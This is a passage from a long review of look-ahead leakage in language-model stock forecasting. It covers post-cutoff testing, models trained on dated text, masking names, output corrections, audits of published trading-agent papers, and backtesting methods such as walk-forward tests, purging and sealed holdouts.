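GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have made little use of what it remembered. Wang asked it for 20-day forecasts from the same market data with and without the companies' names, and adding the names lowered the AUC by 0.047. In 43 pairs of trading simulations that differed only in whether the model saw real names and dates, the named runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because the models held more shares. None of the study's 91 runs earned a significant return beyond what exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained,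 including runs covering 2020 and 2022, which fall before every tested model's cutoff.

### Before and after the cutoff

A simpler check is to run the same system on dates covered by the model's training text and on later dates. Li, Zeng and colleagues did this with five published trading agents, programs that ask a language model what to buy and sell. All five used GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, and traded NASDAQ-100 shares. The earlier period was April to September 2021 and the later one July to December 2024. The market rose 13 to 14 per cent in each.

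Every agent did worse in the later period, with total returns 50 to 72 per cent lower and Sharpe ratios 51 to 62 per cent lower. The paper attributes the drop to memory, but two half-years of results can't establish that. Six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio reliably, and the five agents are not independent tests because they traded the same shares in the same months. The agents' designers may also have tuned them on data from the earlier years, in which case part of the drop is due to backtest overfitting.

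In a second experiment, the researchers altered the agents' inputs for dates in 2022 and early 2023, for instance by deleting news events or replacing prices with a random walk. Between 69 and 82 per cent of the forecasts stayed the same. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were relying on memory, which is plausible, but an agent that answers "buy" most of the time would also give mostly unchanged forecasts. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would have distinguished between the two explanations.

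In their most controlled experiment, they further trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on news and prices for the thirty Dow companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on January to June 2022, which falls inside that period. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 per cent for Qwen and from 55 to 77 per cent for Llama. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Memory alone can therefore produce the kind of accuracy that forecasting tools advertise, while making the model worse at forecasting.

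### Testing only after the cutoff

If every outcome in a test falls after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have read about any of them, even if the text it is tested on was written before the cutoff. For example, a late-2023 forecast of spending in early 2024 causes no look-ahead leakage for a model whose training ended in December 2023.

Testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff leaves a short test window. Wang's most recent data end on 11 November 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna has a cutoff of February 2026, which leaves about 178 trading days and a margin of error of 7.3 percentage points around 50 per cent accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a cutoff of June 2026, has about 94 days and a margin of 10 points. Neither window is long enough to reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 53 per cent from chance. By the time enough data accumulate, users will have moved to a newer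 model with a later cutoff, and the older model's longer record is weak evidence of how its successor will perform.

Testers also need to know where the cutoff is. Companies state it, but they sometimes update a model behind the same name. One check uses perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by a text:

$$PP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

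Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the words of the text, and $P$ is the probability the model gave each word after seeing the ones before it. If it gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A tester calculates perplexity for news from each quarter and looks for when it starts to rise. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DATEDGPT* for a model trained on text up to 2020, using headlines about listed companies from 2013 to 2024. Perplexity started to rise around 2020 and kept rising steadily.

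The method detects whether a model is familiar with a period's text, not whether it knows the period's prices. New subjects and vocabulary also raise perplexity, so a gradual climb doesn't locate a cutoff precisely. Asking the model for outcomes, as in the Kodak example, is a more direct test.

### Training on dated text only

Researchers can avoid the short window by building a separate model for each year from text that existed at the time. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of training text. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, so a page crawled in 2015 may be much older but can't be newer. They also wrote the training questions and answers almost entirely from words in each year's documents, because a modern model writing them could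 have introduced later facts.

These models allow a clean comparison because the versions with and without later text have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text. Yan and colleagues used 61,290 company-days of headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the leak-free test, the model trained on text up to the previous year classified each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share. In the leaky test, the 2024 model classified all of them. A simulated portfolio then bought the shares with good news and shorted those with bad news.

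| Measure | Text up to the previous year | Text up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day return per standard deviation of the signal | 0.283% | 0.330% |
| Average daily return of the portfolio | 0.73% | 1.02% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 3.20 | 3.65 |

Training on later text raised the Sharpe ratio by 14 per cent and the average daily return by 40 per cent. The Sharpe ratio rose less because the leaky portfolio's returns also varied more. A separate family of models with 4 billion parameters showed a smaller gap in Sharpe ratio, 3.37 against 3.52.

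The paper also reports a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 per cent per standard deviation, which looks far larger than the gap in the table. It comes from a regression on the leak-free signal $s_f$ and the difference between the two signals:

$$r = \beta_1 s_f + \beta_2 (s_b - s_f) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,s_f + \beta_2 s_b$$

where $s_b$ is the leaky signal. The right-hand side makes clear that $\beta_2$ is the weight on the leaky model's reading once the other reading is known. Two models with no memory at all would both get positive weights if they made different mistakes, just as a second opinion usually adds something to a first. The premium therefore mixes memory with the ordinary benefit of a second reader, and the simple comparison in the table is a better guide to the size of the leak.

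He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, reached a milder conclusion using dated models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. They used the models to turn each company's daily headlines into lists of numbers, then predicted the next day's returns from those numbers with a regression fitted only on past months. Between January 2008 and July 2023, portfolios based on these predictions did about as well with their dated model as with the much larger Llama 3.1, which had read text from the whole period. They concluded that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. But the two models differ in size and design, so if the dated model happened to suit the task better, that could have hidden a leak in Llama.

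This remedy takes a lot of computing time and limits the quality of the model. Each training round by Yan and colleagues took about 2,000 hours on A100 chips, and the resulting models are tiny by current standards. Old text is also scarce. The first model trained by He and colleagues had only 7 billion tokens from before 2000, so it read the same collection more than 70 times. Nobody could build a 2010 version of a leading commercial model this way, so the method can be used to estimate how much a leak matters, but not how well GPT-6.2 Astra would have forecast in 2010.

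### Hiding names and dates

A model has less to recall if it can't tell which company or year a text is about. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, removed company names and other identifying details from headlines before GPT-3.5 judged them. This raised returns within the training period, although one would expect returns to fall when the model can't use its memory. They attribute the result to a "distraction effect", in which what the model knows about a company interferes with its reading of the headline. GPT-3.5 was also poor at exploiting its memory, so the harm from distraction outweighed the gain from look-ahead. The distraction persists after the cutoff, so hiding names may improve real forecasts too.

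*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, tested ten recent models on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. It replaced every ticker with an alias and every date with a day number, and gave the models only prices, volumes and indicators computed from them. Each model started with a million yuan and traded from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, or 548 trading days. Orders filled at the next day's open, with trading costs included.

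To check that the disguise worked, the researchers asked the same kind of models to identify the stock and date from the disguised data. None of the ten models named the right stock on the first guess in more than 3 per cent of 200 cases. None identified both the stock (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) in more than 1.5 per cent.

| Model | Total return | Part due to choosing individual shares |
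|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9 points |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | −4.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | +0.2 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | −7.4 points |
| Holding the CSI 300 | 36.9% | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | −13.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | −38.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | −43.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9 points |
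| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 points |

Half of the models beat the index, but not because they chose good shares. They tended to buy volatile shares that had been rising, and such shares did well in that market. The last column shows each portfolio's return after subtracting what it would have earned from the general market and from nine investment styles, such as holding shares that had recently risen. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was above zero, and barely. (This column averages several runs of each model and the first gives the median, so the two are not exactly comparable.) A conventional machine-learning model trained on data from before 2024 returned 86.6 per cent.

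Zhu and colleagues also compared runs using real names with runs using aliases, but only for Step-3.5-Flash. With real names, the model's stated reasons included facts that were not in the data, such as that Kweichow Moutai is a leading liquor company. With aliases, they included only returns and volatility. The results hardly changed. Over ten windows of about 43 days, the median return was −2.1 per cent with real names and −1.8 per cent with aliases. This suggests that familiar names influenced the model's explanations more than its returns.

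News is harder to disguise than prices, because a headline about a rocket company and its billionaire founder identifies the company without naming it. For the blind runs, Wang also masked well-known people and products, removed dates and rescaled prices, including the price targets in headlines. Each of these steps deletes information a real investor would have had, and Gao and colleagues argue that subtler cues that can trigger a model's memory remain anyway.

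### Correcting the output

A further group of methods leaves the model's training alone and adjusts its answers as it writes them. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, change those scores with the help of two small models. They train one on text the large model should forget, and the other on text it should keep:

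$$\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{keep}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

The correction makes a word less likely if the "forget" model scores it higher than the other small model does, and leaves the word's score unchanged if the two models score it equally. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

They applied this to Gemma, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, using two versions with 4 billion each, which adds about 30 per cent to the computation for each word. When they asked the corrected model to suggest takeover targets, it named far fewer of the real deals it had memorised, and its score on a general knowledge test barely fell. In another test, they made it forget how two airlines had performed in 2014 to 2016 but keep the reports from 2022 to 2024, and its choice of airline shares changed accordingly. However, that test removed old knowledge,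 while a backtest needs to remove later knowledge, and neither experiment measured the effect on backtest returns. The correction also adds noise when the models' formats differ, such as when a small model predicts a ticker where the large one is about to write a bullet point.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, need no second model. Their method, FinCAD, runs the same model twice. One prompt contains the financial data for the decision. The other contains only the company and date, with an instruction optimised to bring out whatever the model remembers. The method then subtracts the second set of scores:

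$$\ell = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{memory}}$$

The correction strength $\alpha$ varies by company and date. It is high when the model is more certain about a company on that date than it usually is, which suggests a specific memory, and zero otherwise. A model that is always optimistic about Nvidia gets little correction, because constant optimism doesn't suggest a memory of a particular quarter.

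They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon shares from 2010 to 2020. The correction lowered the final value of the simulated accounts by an average of 19 per cent for Phi-4 and 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, and the largest average reduction for any model was 67 per cent. In 2025, after every model's cutoff, the correction did not change Phi-4's results and changed Qwen's for only two of the five shares. The correction therefore mainly affects periods the models could remember from training.

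Lower returns after the correction do not prove that memory had inflated the original ones. Buying and holding Nvidia would have turned $100,000 into about $1.38 million. Qwen made $1.09 million without the correction and $237,000 with it. Its uncorrected accounts trailed buy-and-hold for all five companies, which would be surprising if the model was trading on knowledge of the future. The simulated trader could only buy shares or hold cash, so anything that made it more hesitant to buy would have lowered its returns on shares that rose this much. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they can't exactly separate the effects of memory and reasoning on the change.

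Their comparison of rankings avoids part of this problem. They ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and measured how well the 2010–2020 ranking matched the 2025 ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. Hiding names lowered it to 0.55, and a strongly worded instruction not to use later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. With eleven models and one later year, the improvement from 0.78 to 0.85 could easily be chance. The instruction's failure fits other evidence that a model can't reliably tell which of its associations came from after a given date.

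The method requires access to the model's scores, which some commercial services don't provide, and an extra calculation for every word. It can also worsen the model's performance. At a fixed strength, one of the five models scored 21 percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from how the forecaster uses the language model. He et al. used the model only to turn each headline into a numerical summary, then forecast with a regression on past returns, so outcomes in the model's training data had few ways to affect the forecast. An agent that decides whether to buy Nvidia in a 2015 backtest can act directly on training data showing that the company later became enormous.

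The size of the leak also tends to depend on the size of the company. Journalists write far more about the largest firms, and the training text may never mention a small firm's share price on a given day. FinCAD's correction cut Qwen's result by 45 per cent on the five giants, 27 per cent on a medium-sized company and 1 per cent on a small one, although Phi-4 did not follow this pattern. A study of famous shares will therefore tend to find a larger leak than one that covers thousands of companies.

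The prediction horizon probably has a similar effect. Articles often mention that a share doubled in a year, but rarely whether it rose on an ordinary Tuesday. That would explain why GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 20-day moves so well while Llama's answers about single days were barely better than guesses, although the two models also differ greatly in ability. Larger models tend to remember more, so the small gap that Yan and colleagues measured in a 1.3-billion-parameter model may understate the leak in a leading commercial model.

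The studies also measure leakage in different ways. In a before-and-after test, changes in the market can be mistaken for leakage. When a study corrects a model's outputs, so can any harm the correction does to the model. Both methods can therefore overstate the leakage. Training two models that differ only in whether they have read the test period isolates it best, and that design gave one of the smaller estimates.

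### What survives without the leak

Some predictability remains after the memory is removed. In 2024, after Llama's cutoff, Gao and colleagues' headline forecasts still predicted the next day's return. A forecast one step better went with an extra 0.44 per cent (t-statistic 6.47). That is about twice the effect in the years the model had read about, so the value of a forecast can vary considerably between periods for reasons other than memory. Yan and colleagues' leak-free portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, and He and colleagues report 4.50 for their dated model from 2017 to 2023. These results agree with Lopez-Lira and Tang's test of GPT-4 after its cutoff.

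It is less clear whether anyone could earn these returns. He and colleagues count the return from one close to the next and include headlines up to the 4 p.m. close, so a trader would have to read the last headlines and buy at almost the same moment. Wang measured returns from the next morning's open for 56 large US companies. GPT-5.6 Luna's reading of the headlines had a statistically significant correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, but a cost of 0.027 per cent for each purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain.

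## How common these faults are in published studies

Several researchers have recently counted how often these faults occur in published studies, mostly studies of trading with language models. Henry Zhang, an independent researcher, published the most carefully designed count, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, in November 2026.

### An audit with its rules fixed in advance

Zhang started with 233 papers and kept the 91 that described a trading agent or an automated search for trading signals, or that reported a headline Sharpe ratio or yearly return. Most were preprints from 2024 to 2026. Before assessing any of them, Zhang recorded the list of papers, ten questions to ask of each, the analysis program and five predictions in a version-control system, which logs every later change. This pre-registration stops an auditor from adjusting the questions to suit the answers.

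Language models then answered the ten questions from the full texts. Each answer had to include a quotation of 5 to 30 words, and a script confirmed that every quotation appeared in the paper. The coder could still have misunderstood a passage it quoted correctly. A second coder repeated the work on 18 random papers without seeing the first answers. The two agreed on trading costs for all 18 papers, and on leakage controls and trial counts for 16. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 18 is 67 to 97 per cent, so the error rate on the harder questions is uncertain.

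Sixteen papers had no trading test. The other 75 break down like this:

| Practice | Papers | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Deducts a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Models costs from data | 7 | 9% |
| Does not discuss leakage through training data | 30 | 40% |
| Mentions this leakage without controlling for it | 24 | 32% |
| Controls for it | 21 | 28% |
| Reports a trial count | 23 | 31% |
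| Adjusts the result for multiple testing | 7 | 9% |
| Combines costs, a leakage control and a trial count | 5 | 7% |

Among the 69 papers that state the length of their test, the median length is 12 months, and 18 of the tests covered six months or less. Thirteen papers give a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median is 2.0. The best of 25 unskilled strategies would have about the same expected Sharpe ratio in a one-year test.

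In Zhang's audit, 50 of 75 papers, or two thirds, may have tested a language model on a period covered by its training data and did nothing to control for leakage. The model's training cutoff fell before the test period in 24 papers and did not in 22, and Zhang could not tell for the other 29. Of the 51 papers in the last two groups, 50 had no control for leakage. That share was almost certain to be near 100 per cent, because the most common control is to test after the cutoff, and papers known to do that are not among the 51. Even the two-thirds figure may be too high, because Zhang did not look up cutoffs that the papers left out.

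Two of the five predictions held. The median test window was no longer than 12 months, and most papers whose test might overlap the training data did not deal with the problem. The other three failed. Zhang had expected fewer than 10 per cent of papers to disclose how many versions they tried, and fewer than 5 per cent to adjust for it, but 40 per cent gave a count or an adjusted result. However, 13 of the 23 counts were repeated runs of one system with different random seeds, which measure how much its results vary, not how many alternatives the researchers tried. Without those, the share is 23 per cent, still more than twice the predicted maximum.

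The other failed predictions were that papers with shorter tests, and papers that ignored costs, would report higher Sharpe ratios. Among the 13 usable ratios, the rank correlation between Sharpe ratio and test length was only −0.10 (p = 0.36). The two papers that ignored costs had a median ratio of 3.46, against 1.62 for the eleven that deducted them, but two papers are too few to establish much (p = 0.10). The audit therefore shows that the faults are common, but not how much they raised the published results.

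The 91 papers also come from one person's collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang builds and sells research tools in this area, so he has a commercial interest in finding that current practice is poor. He released the answers, quotations and analysis program, which lets others check the counts.

### How well the counts agree

Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, reviewed 30 studies of trading, portfolio choice and signal discovery with language models. They checked whether a reader could recover the details of each test from public material. They found at least some information about when trades took place in 26 studies, at least some about the dates of the data in 25, and a clear held-out test in 21. Only 14 studies gave any recoverable information about trading costs or turnover, and none of them got the full mark on that item.

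The review's coding was strict. Lopez-Lira and Tang got only partial credit for costs, although they report their portfolio's turnover and its returns at several cost levels. The counts are also provisional, since Zhang notes that a later version of the review withholds them until its authors have validated them.

Yao and Zheng use a worked example to show why omitting trading costs matters. They used a fixed formula in place of a language model to trade shares in ten large US companies from the start of 2023 to June 2024. The formula gained 147 per cent without costs, 131 per cent at a cost of 0.1 per cent of the value traded, and 108 per cent at 0.25 per cent. Holding the ten shares gained 120 per cent, so which strategy looks better depends on the assumed cost.

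Two other reviews cover similar ground. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, surveyed 80 studies of trading agents published up to September 2026. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, examined 18 well-known papers in more detail. All four reviews found that about half of the studies deal with trading costs in some way:

| Review | Studies assessed on costs | Some treatment of costs |
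|---|---|---|
| *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* | 75 | 49% |
| Yao and Zheng | 30 | 47% |
| Xia and colleagues | 80 | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 | 50% |

The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence because their samples overlap, with nine of Xu and colleagues' 18 papers also in Yao and Zheng's sample. Reviewers can also read the same paper differently. Yao and Zheng found no cost information in the paper on CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency agent, while Xu and colleagues found a proportional fee.

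Xia and colleagues' figure also combines two groups of studies with very different reporting rates. Only 1 of the 19 studies from their first search, which ended in March 2026, reported costs, compared with 46 of the 61 from a later search. Reporting may have improved, but the first search also covered more databases, and the reviewers checked the coding of its papers more thoroughly. They say they can't separate these effects.

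Survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist, is even harder to count. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) reports that 26.8 per cent of 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 acknowledged look-ahead bias, but only two papers (1.2 per cent) dealt with survivorship bias. That sample covers language models in finance generally, and survivorship bias matters little in a paper that doesn't test a trading strategy. Xia and colleagues count 48 of their 80 studies as addressing, in some way, the list of companies or its survivors, but Xu and colleagues found no backtest that reconstructed the list as it stood at the time.

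### What the faults look like in individual papers

Xu and colleagues give examples with details that percentages don't include. FinMem, which presents an agent that stores past news and decisions in a layered memory, tested the agent with several attitudes to risk and chose the one with the highest return during the test period. It also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for using the test period to make that choice.

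FinCon, a system of several cooperating agents, could trade only shares with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied this rule at the start of the test, because it depends on news published during the test. It probably favours companies that became more prominent, although Xu and colleagues did not measure the effect on returns.

CryptoTrade justified its choice of coins by their market values on 2 June 2024, but its main tests used data from 2023. If the researchers chose the coins by those values, they excluded any coin that had collapsed in between.

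Ten of the 18 papers tested on real market prices and gave full dates, and in eight of those ten the longest test lasted less than a year. Xu and colleagues found no correction for multiple testing in any evaluation. Four papers reported separate results for at least two defined market periods, the minimum needed to show that a result does not depend on one kind of market.

These reviewers picked their papers by hand and refined their criteria as they read, so their results aren't estimates of how common each fault is. They also gave a paper full marks only if every relevant experiment in it met every requirement.

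### The literature on Bitcoin

For Bitcoin forecasting in general, Baquero screened about 120 search results, read about 40 papers in full and kept 23 for discussion. He sorted them into three tiers:

| Tier | Kind of evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated tests on new data as time moves forward | 14 |
| 2 | One split by date into training and test data | 4 |
| 3 | In-sample results only, or a model chosen on the full dataset | 5 |

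The top tier is large because Baquero deliberately looked for rigorous studies. He judges that most other papers belong in Tier 3, but he did not count them. His sorting is also somewhat generous, since in his table he describes the evaluation in four of the Tier 1 studies only as an out-of-sample split, the same label he gives to a Tier 2 study.

His main finding is that no peer-reviewed study has shown a model that reliably beats using today's price as the forecast one to six months ahead, across different kinds of market. Only his own preprint with Tinoco has tested this properly, so the finding reflects a lack of proper tests as much as evidence that the models fail.

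Some results for daily forecasts are more positive. Baquero reports that Gradojevic and colleagues beat a random walk in daily forecasts with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using indicators calculated from past prices. Yae and Tian found that well-known predictors of cryptocurrency returns failed on new data, except for a measure of how closely a coin moves with the stock market. That measure gave an out-of-sample $R^2$ of up to 2.7 per cent for Bitcoin, which would correspond to a directional accuracy of about 55 per cent if returns were normally distributed.

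Gurgul and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using text. They used a language model to label news and social-media posts as bullish or bearish, which raised profits and Sharpe ratios in repeated daily tests on data from 2011 to March 2023. They compared the results with buying and holding but did not report them separately for rising and falling markets.

Researchers who measure directional accuracy on new data mostly get results in the low to middle 50s per cent, far below the figures that promoters calculate from price errors. In one of the most cited papers in the field, McNally, Roche and Caton reported 52 per cent in 2018 for a neural network that forecast the direction of Bitcoin's price. Their whole dataset ran from 2013 to 2016, at most 1,461 days. Even if they had tested on all of those days, the margin of error around 50 per cent would be 2.6 points, so the result is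 indistinguishable from guessing.

### Two trading agents tested over twenty years

A strategy may work even if the paper describing it omits costs or doesn't state its model's cutoff, and complete reporting doesn't guarantee that a strategy works. Audits of reporting can therefore show that the published evidence is weak, but not that the models fail. Testing that requires running the models again on more data.

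Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, did this for FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, because both had public code. The original tests covered six months and five or six assets. Such short tests were common. For example, the paper on another system, TradingAgents, used three months and three shares.

Li and colleagues first repeated FinMem's test on four shares from October 2022 to April 2023. The original paper reported a gain of 61.8 per cent on Tesla. They got 19.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 per cent with the larger GPT-4o. For Microsoft, the original gain was 23.3 per cent, and the new results were a loss of 7.1 per cent and a gain of 12.8 per cent. The results depended heavily on the underlying model, even over the same dates.

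Li and colleagues also argue that extending the test by two months turned FinMem's 23.3 per cent gain on Microsoft into a 22.0 per cent loss. The extension alone can't explain this, because the reversal would take a fall of 37 per cent and the largest fall from a peak in the longer test was 29 per cent. The longer result came from the paper on FinCon, a competing system, and must describe a different run. The comparison is good evidence that FinMem's results vary between runs, but not that two extra months reversed them.

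The main experiment covered 2004 to 2023. Each year the researchers took the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market, and picked a few by a fixed rule. They ran every strategy on each chosen share and averaged the results. Depending on the rule, this covered 63 to 91 different companies. The table gives the results for two rules and includes ARIMA, a classical statistical model that forecasts from past prices, for comparison.

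| Strategy | Five random shares: yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Shares with the largest recent gains: yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

Buying and holding had a higher Sharpe ratio than either agent under both rules. FinAgent had the highest yearly return for recent winners, 14.0 per cent, but its returns swung much more than those of ARIMA, which returned 13.3 per cent. FinMem traded so often that its commissions, relative to its results, were five to nine times FinAgent's.

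Part of the gap has nothing to do with forecasting, because the agents could only buy a share or hold cash, and an investor who spends time in cash while prices rise tends to trail one who holds the share throughout. To allow for this, Li and colleagues estimated alpha, the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's estimate for recent winners was 6.6 per cent, but with a p-value of 0.35 it could easily be luck. Moderate skill could also have gone undetected.

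They conclude that the agents were too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20 per cent, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, against 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when it fell by at least 20 per cent, FinAgent's average was −0.38, against −0.28 for buying and holding. The second comparison is weak because the index fell that far in only one or two calendar years of the period.

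GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of the test period. Any leakage from this should have helped the agents, so it is unlikely to explain their poor results. The experiment undermines the original claims for FinMem and FinAgent, but both are early designs and GPT-4o is now several generations old, so it doesn't show how well a system built on a current model could do.

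## Testing a forecaster so that the result can be trusted

FinMem and FinAgent looked profitable over six months, but over twenty years they had lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding, so the choice of test can matter as much as the model. Stronger tests leave fewer ways for a model without skill to score well, but they require more time or data.

### A single split by date

The simplest sound test splits the data by date, so that the model doesn't train on days later than those it is tested on. But this gives one score from one market period, and the builder can keep adjusting the model after seeing that score.

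A date split also misses future information hidden inside a row of data. Scrambling the future data can reveal such leaks, but Wang found that whether it does depends on where the scrambling starts. Wang's agents made a decision at every fifth market close, and a headline from the evening after a close changes the input for that day only. Scrambling from fixed points in the period missed every planted one-day leak in the 2026 data, while scrambling from the decision days caught all 48 planted leaks.

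### The walk-forward test

A walk-forward test repeats the date split several times. Suppose a model forecasts whether a share index will be higher in five trading days, and the data start in January 2016:

| Step | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 to 2021 | 2022 |
| 2 | 2016 to 2022 | 2023 |
| 3 | 2016 to 2023 | 2024 |
| 4 | 2016 to 2024 | 2025 |

The builder joins the four test years into one record of about 1,000 daily forecasts, which cover about 200 separate five-day periods. Every forecast comes from a model trained only on earlier data and updated once a year, much as a trader would use it. Some builders also drop the oldest year of training data at each step, so that the model isn't trained on outdated market conditions.

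The combined score can hide a failure. A model that was right 45 per cent of the time in 2022, when shares fell, and 57 per cent in the three rising years would score 54 per cent overall. The design also sets no limit on the number of attempts, so repeated runs can turn all four test years into validation data.

### Purging and the embargo

When outcomes take several days to arrive, the last training examples before the test can contain prices from the test period. In step 3, the first test day is 2 January 2024. The outcome of the training example from 29 December 2023 is whether the index was higher five trading days later, on 8 January, so it depends on a test-period price. Purging removes every training example whose outcome falls in the test period, here those from 22, 26, 27, 28 and 29 December. The example from 21 December stays because its outcome was known at the close on 29 December,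 when the five purged outcomes were still unknown.

The number of examples to purge equals the forecast horizon, so a 21-day forecast requires purging 21 examples. The boundary between training and validation data needs the same purge.

An embargo is an extra gap for influences that outlast the outcome period, such as a takeover story that news sites repeat for two weeks. A ten-day embargo in step 3 would also remove the examples from 8 to 21 December. Embargoes matter most in cross-validation, where the tester tests on each block of history in turn and trains on the rest, including later years. The 20-day average on the first day after a test block is calculated almost entirely from test-period prices, so the tester also drops some days after the block from the training data.

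Purging and embargoes stop information from leaking between the training and test data, but they don't correct for repeated attempts or for a language model trained on text about the test years.

### Separate holdout periods in different markets

According to Zhang and Zhang, hedge funds commonly test a strategy over at least one full market cycle, with both a rising and a falling phase. Many academic tests are much shorter. Among widely used collections of tweets and prices, BigData22 and CIKM18 cover about a year each, and ACL18 covers about two. As an example of a signal that changed with the market, Zhang and Zhang cite news about the fund manager Cathie Wood, which seemed to go with gains in growth shares until 2022. The link weakened or reversed in 2022 and 2023.

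The remedy is to report results for each kind of market separately, over dates the tester fixed in advance. Baquero requires this as well as walk-forward testing.

Separate periods are shorter, so each result is noisier. A model with a true accuracy of 55 per cent passes a one-year test 47 per cent of the time, so it would pass three in a row only about one time in ten. A fairer rule is to require significance over all the periods together, and to treat a score far below the baseline in any one period as a warning.

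### The sealed holdout and a plan written in advance

A sealed holdout allows only one attempt. The builder sets data aside before any modelling, finishes the model without it, writes down what will count as success, opens the data once and reports the result whatever it is. The written plan, called a pre-registration, states the model, the measure and the hypotheses, and has a date that others can check.

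Sarkar's study began as a re-examination of the Adaptive Financial Transformer, whose "regime-gated attention" is meant to weight groups of inputs according to market conditions. In the trained network, the weights were almost equal across all eleven groups, and removing the mechanism did not make the forecasts worse. For the sealed test, Sarkar therefore used a simpler system for S&P 500 companies, which averaged the rankings from three ordinary models and two rules for betting that recent price moves would reverse.

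Sarkar made every design decision on data from 2016 to 2022, using yearly walk-forward tests with purging. The 21-day forecasts looked clearly better than the five-day ones, so Sarkar pre-registered the 21-day system as the main test and the five-day system as a secondary one, then opened the data for 2023 to 2025. Skill here is the average daily correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of shares, and the Sharpe ratios are net of a 0.05 per cent cost per purchase or sale.

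| System | Skill, development | Skill, holdout | Sharpe ratio, development | Sharpe ratio, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (main test) | 0.040 | 0.0003 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 5 days (secondary test) | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The 21-day system failed (p = 0.49), even though its development results came from purged walk-forward tests. Sarkar notes that its signals reversed in 2023 and 2024, when a few large technology companies led the market, and that three years is too short to tell whether this was bad luck or a lasting change.

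The five-day system kept most of its skill and had a p-value of 0.038, which would narrowly miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 if the system were counted as one of two attempts. Its Sharpe ratio of 0.34 has a standard error of nearly 0.6 and falls to 0.05 if the trading cost doubles. Sarkar describes the result as evidence that needs to be confirmed on data from 2026 onwards. Without the pre-registration, someone could have presented the five-day system as the original plan.

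The first version of the same paper had none of these safeguards. On its test window, always forecasting a rise had higher directional accuracy than either reported version of the network, which the paper didn't mention. The paper also stated a trading cost that the code never deducted, and gave confidence intervals for baselines that had been trained only once. Sarkar found these errors in an audit of the original code and published them.

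A sealed holdout still covers past events, which the builder may remember and which may appear in a language model's training data. Sealing it also doesn't correct flaws in the data. Sarkar chose all the companies from the current S&P 500 list, so firms that had dropped out of the index were missing from the holdout as well.

### Forecasts recorded before the event

A forward test scores forecasts of events that have not happened yet, so the model cannot already know the outcomes. The tester records each forecast with a timestamp where nobody can alter it later, then waits for the outcome. In the Samaya test, the forecasts were recorded with a journalist.

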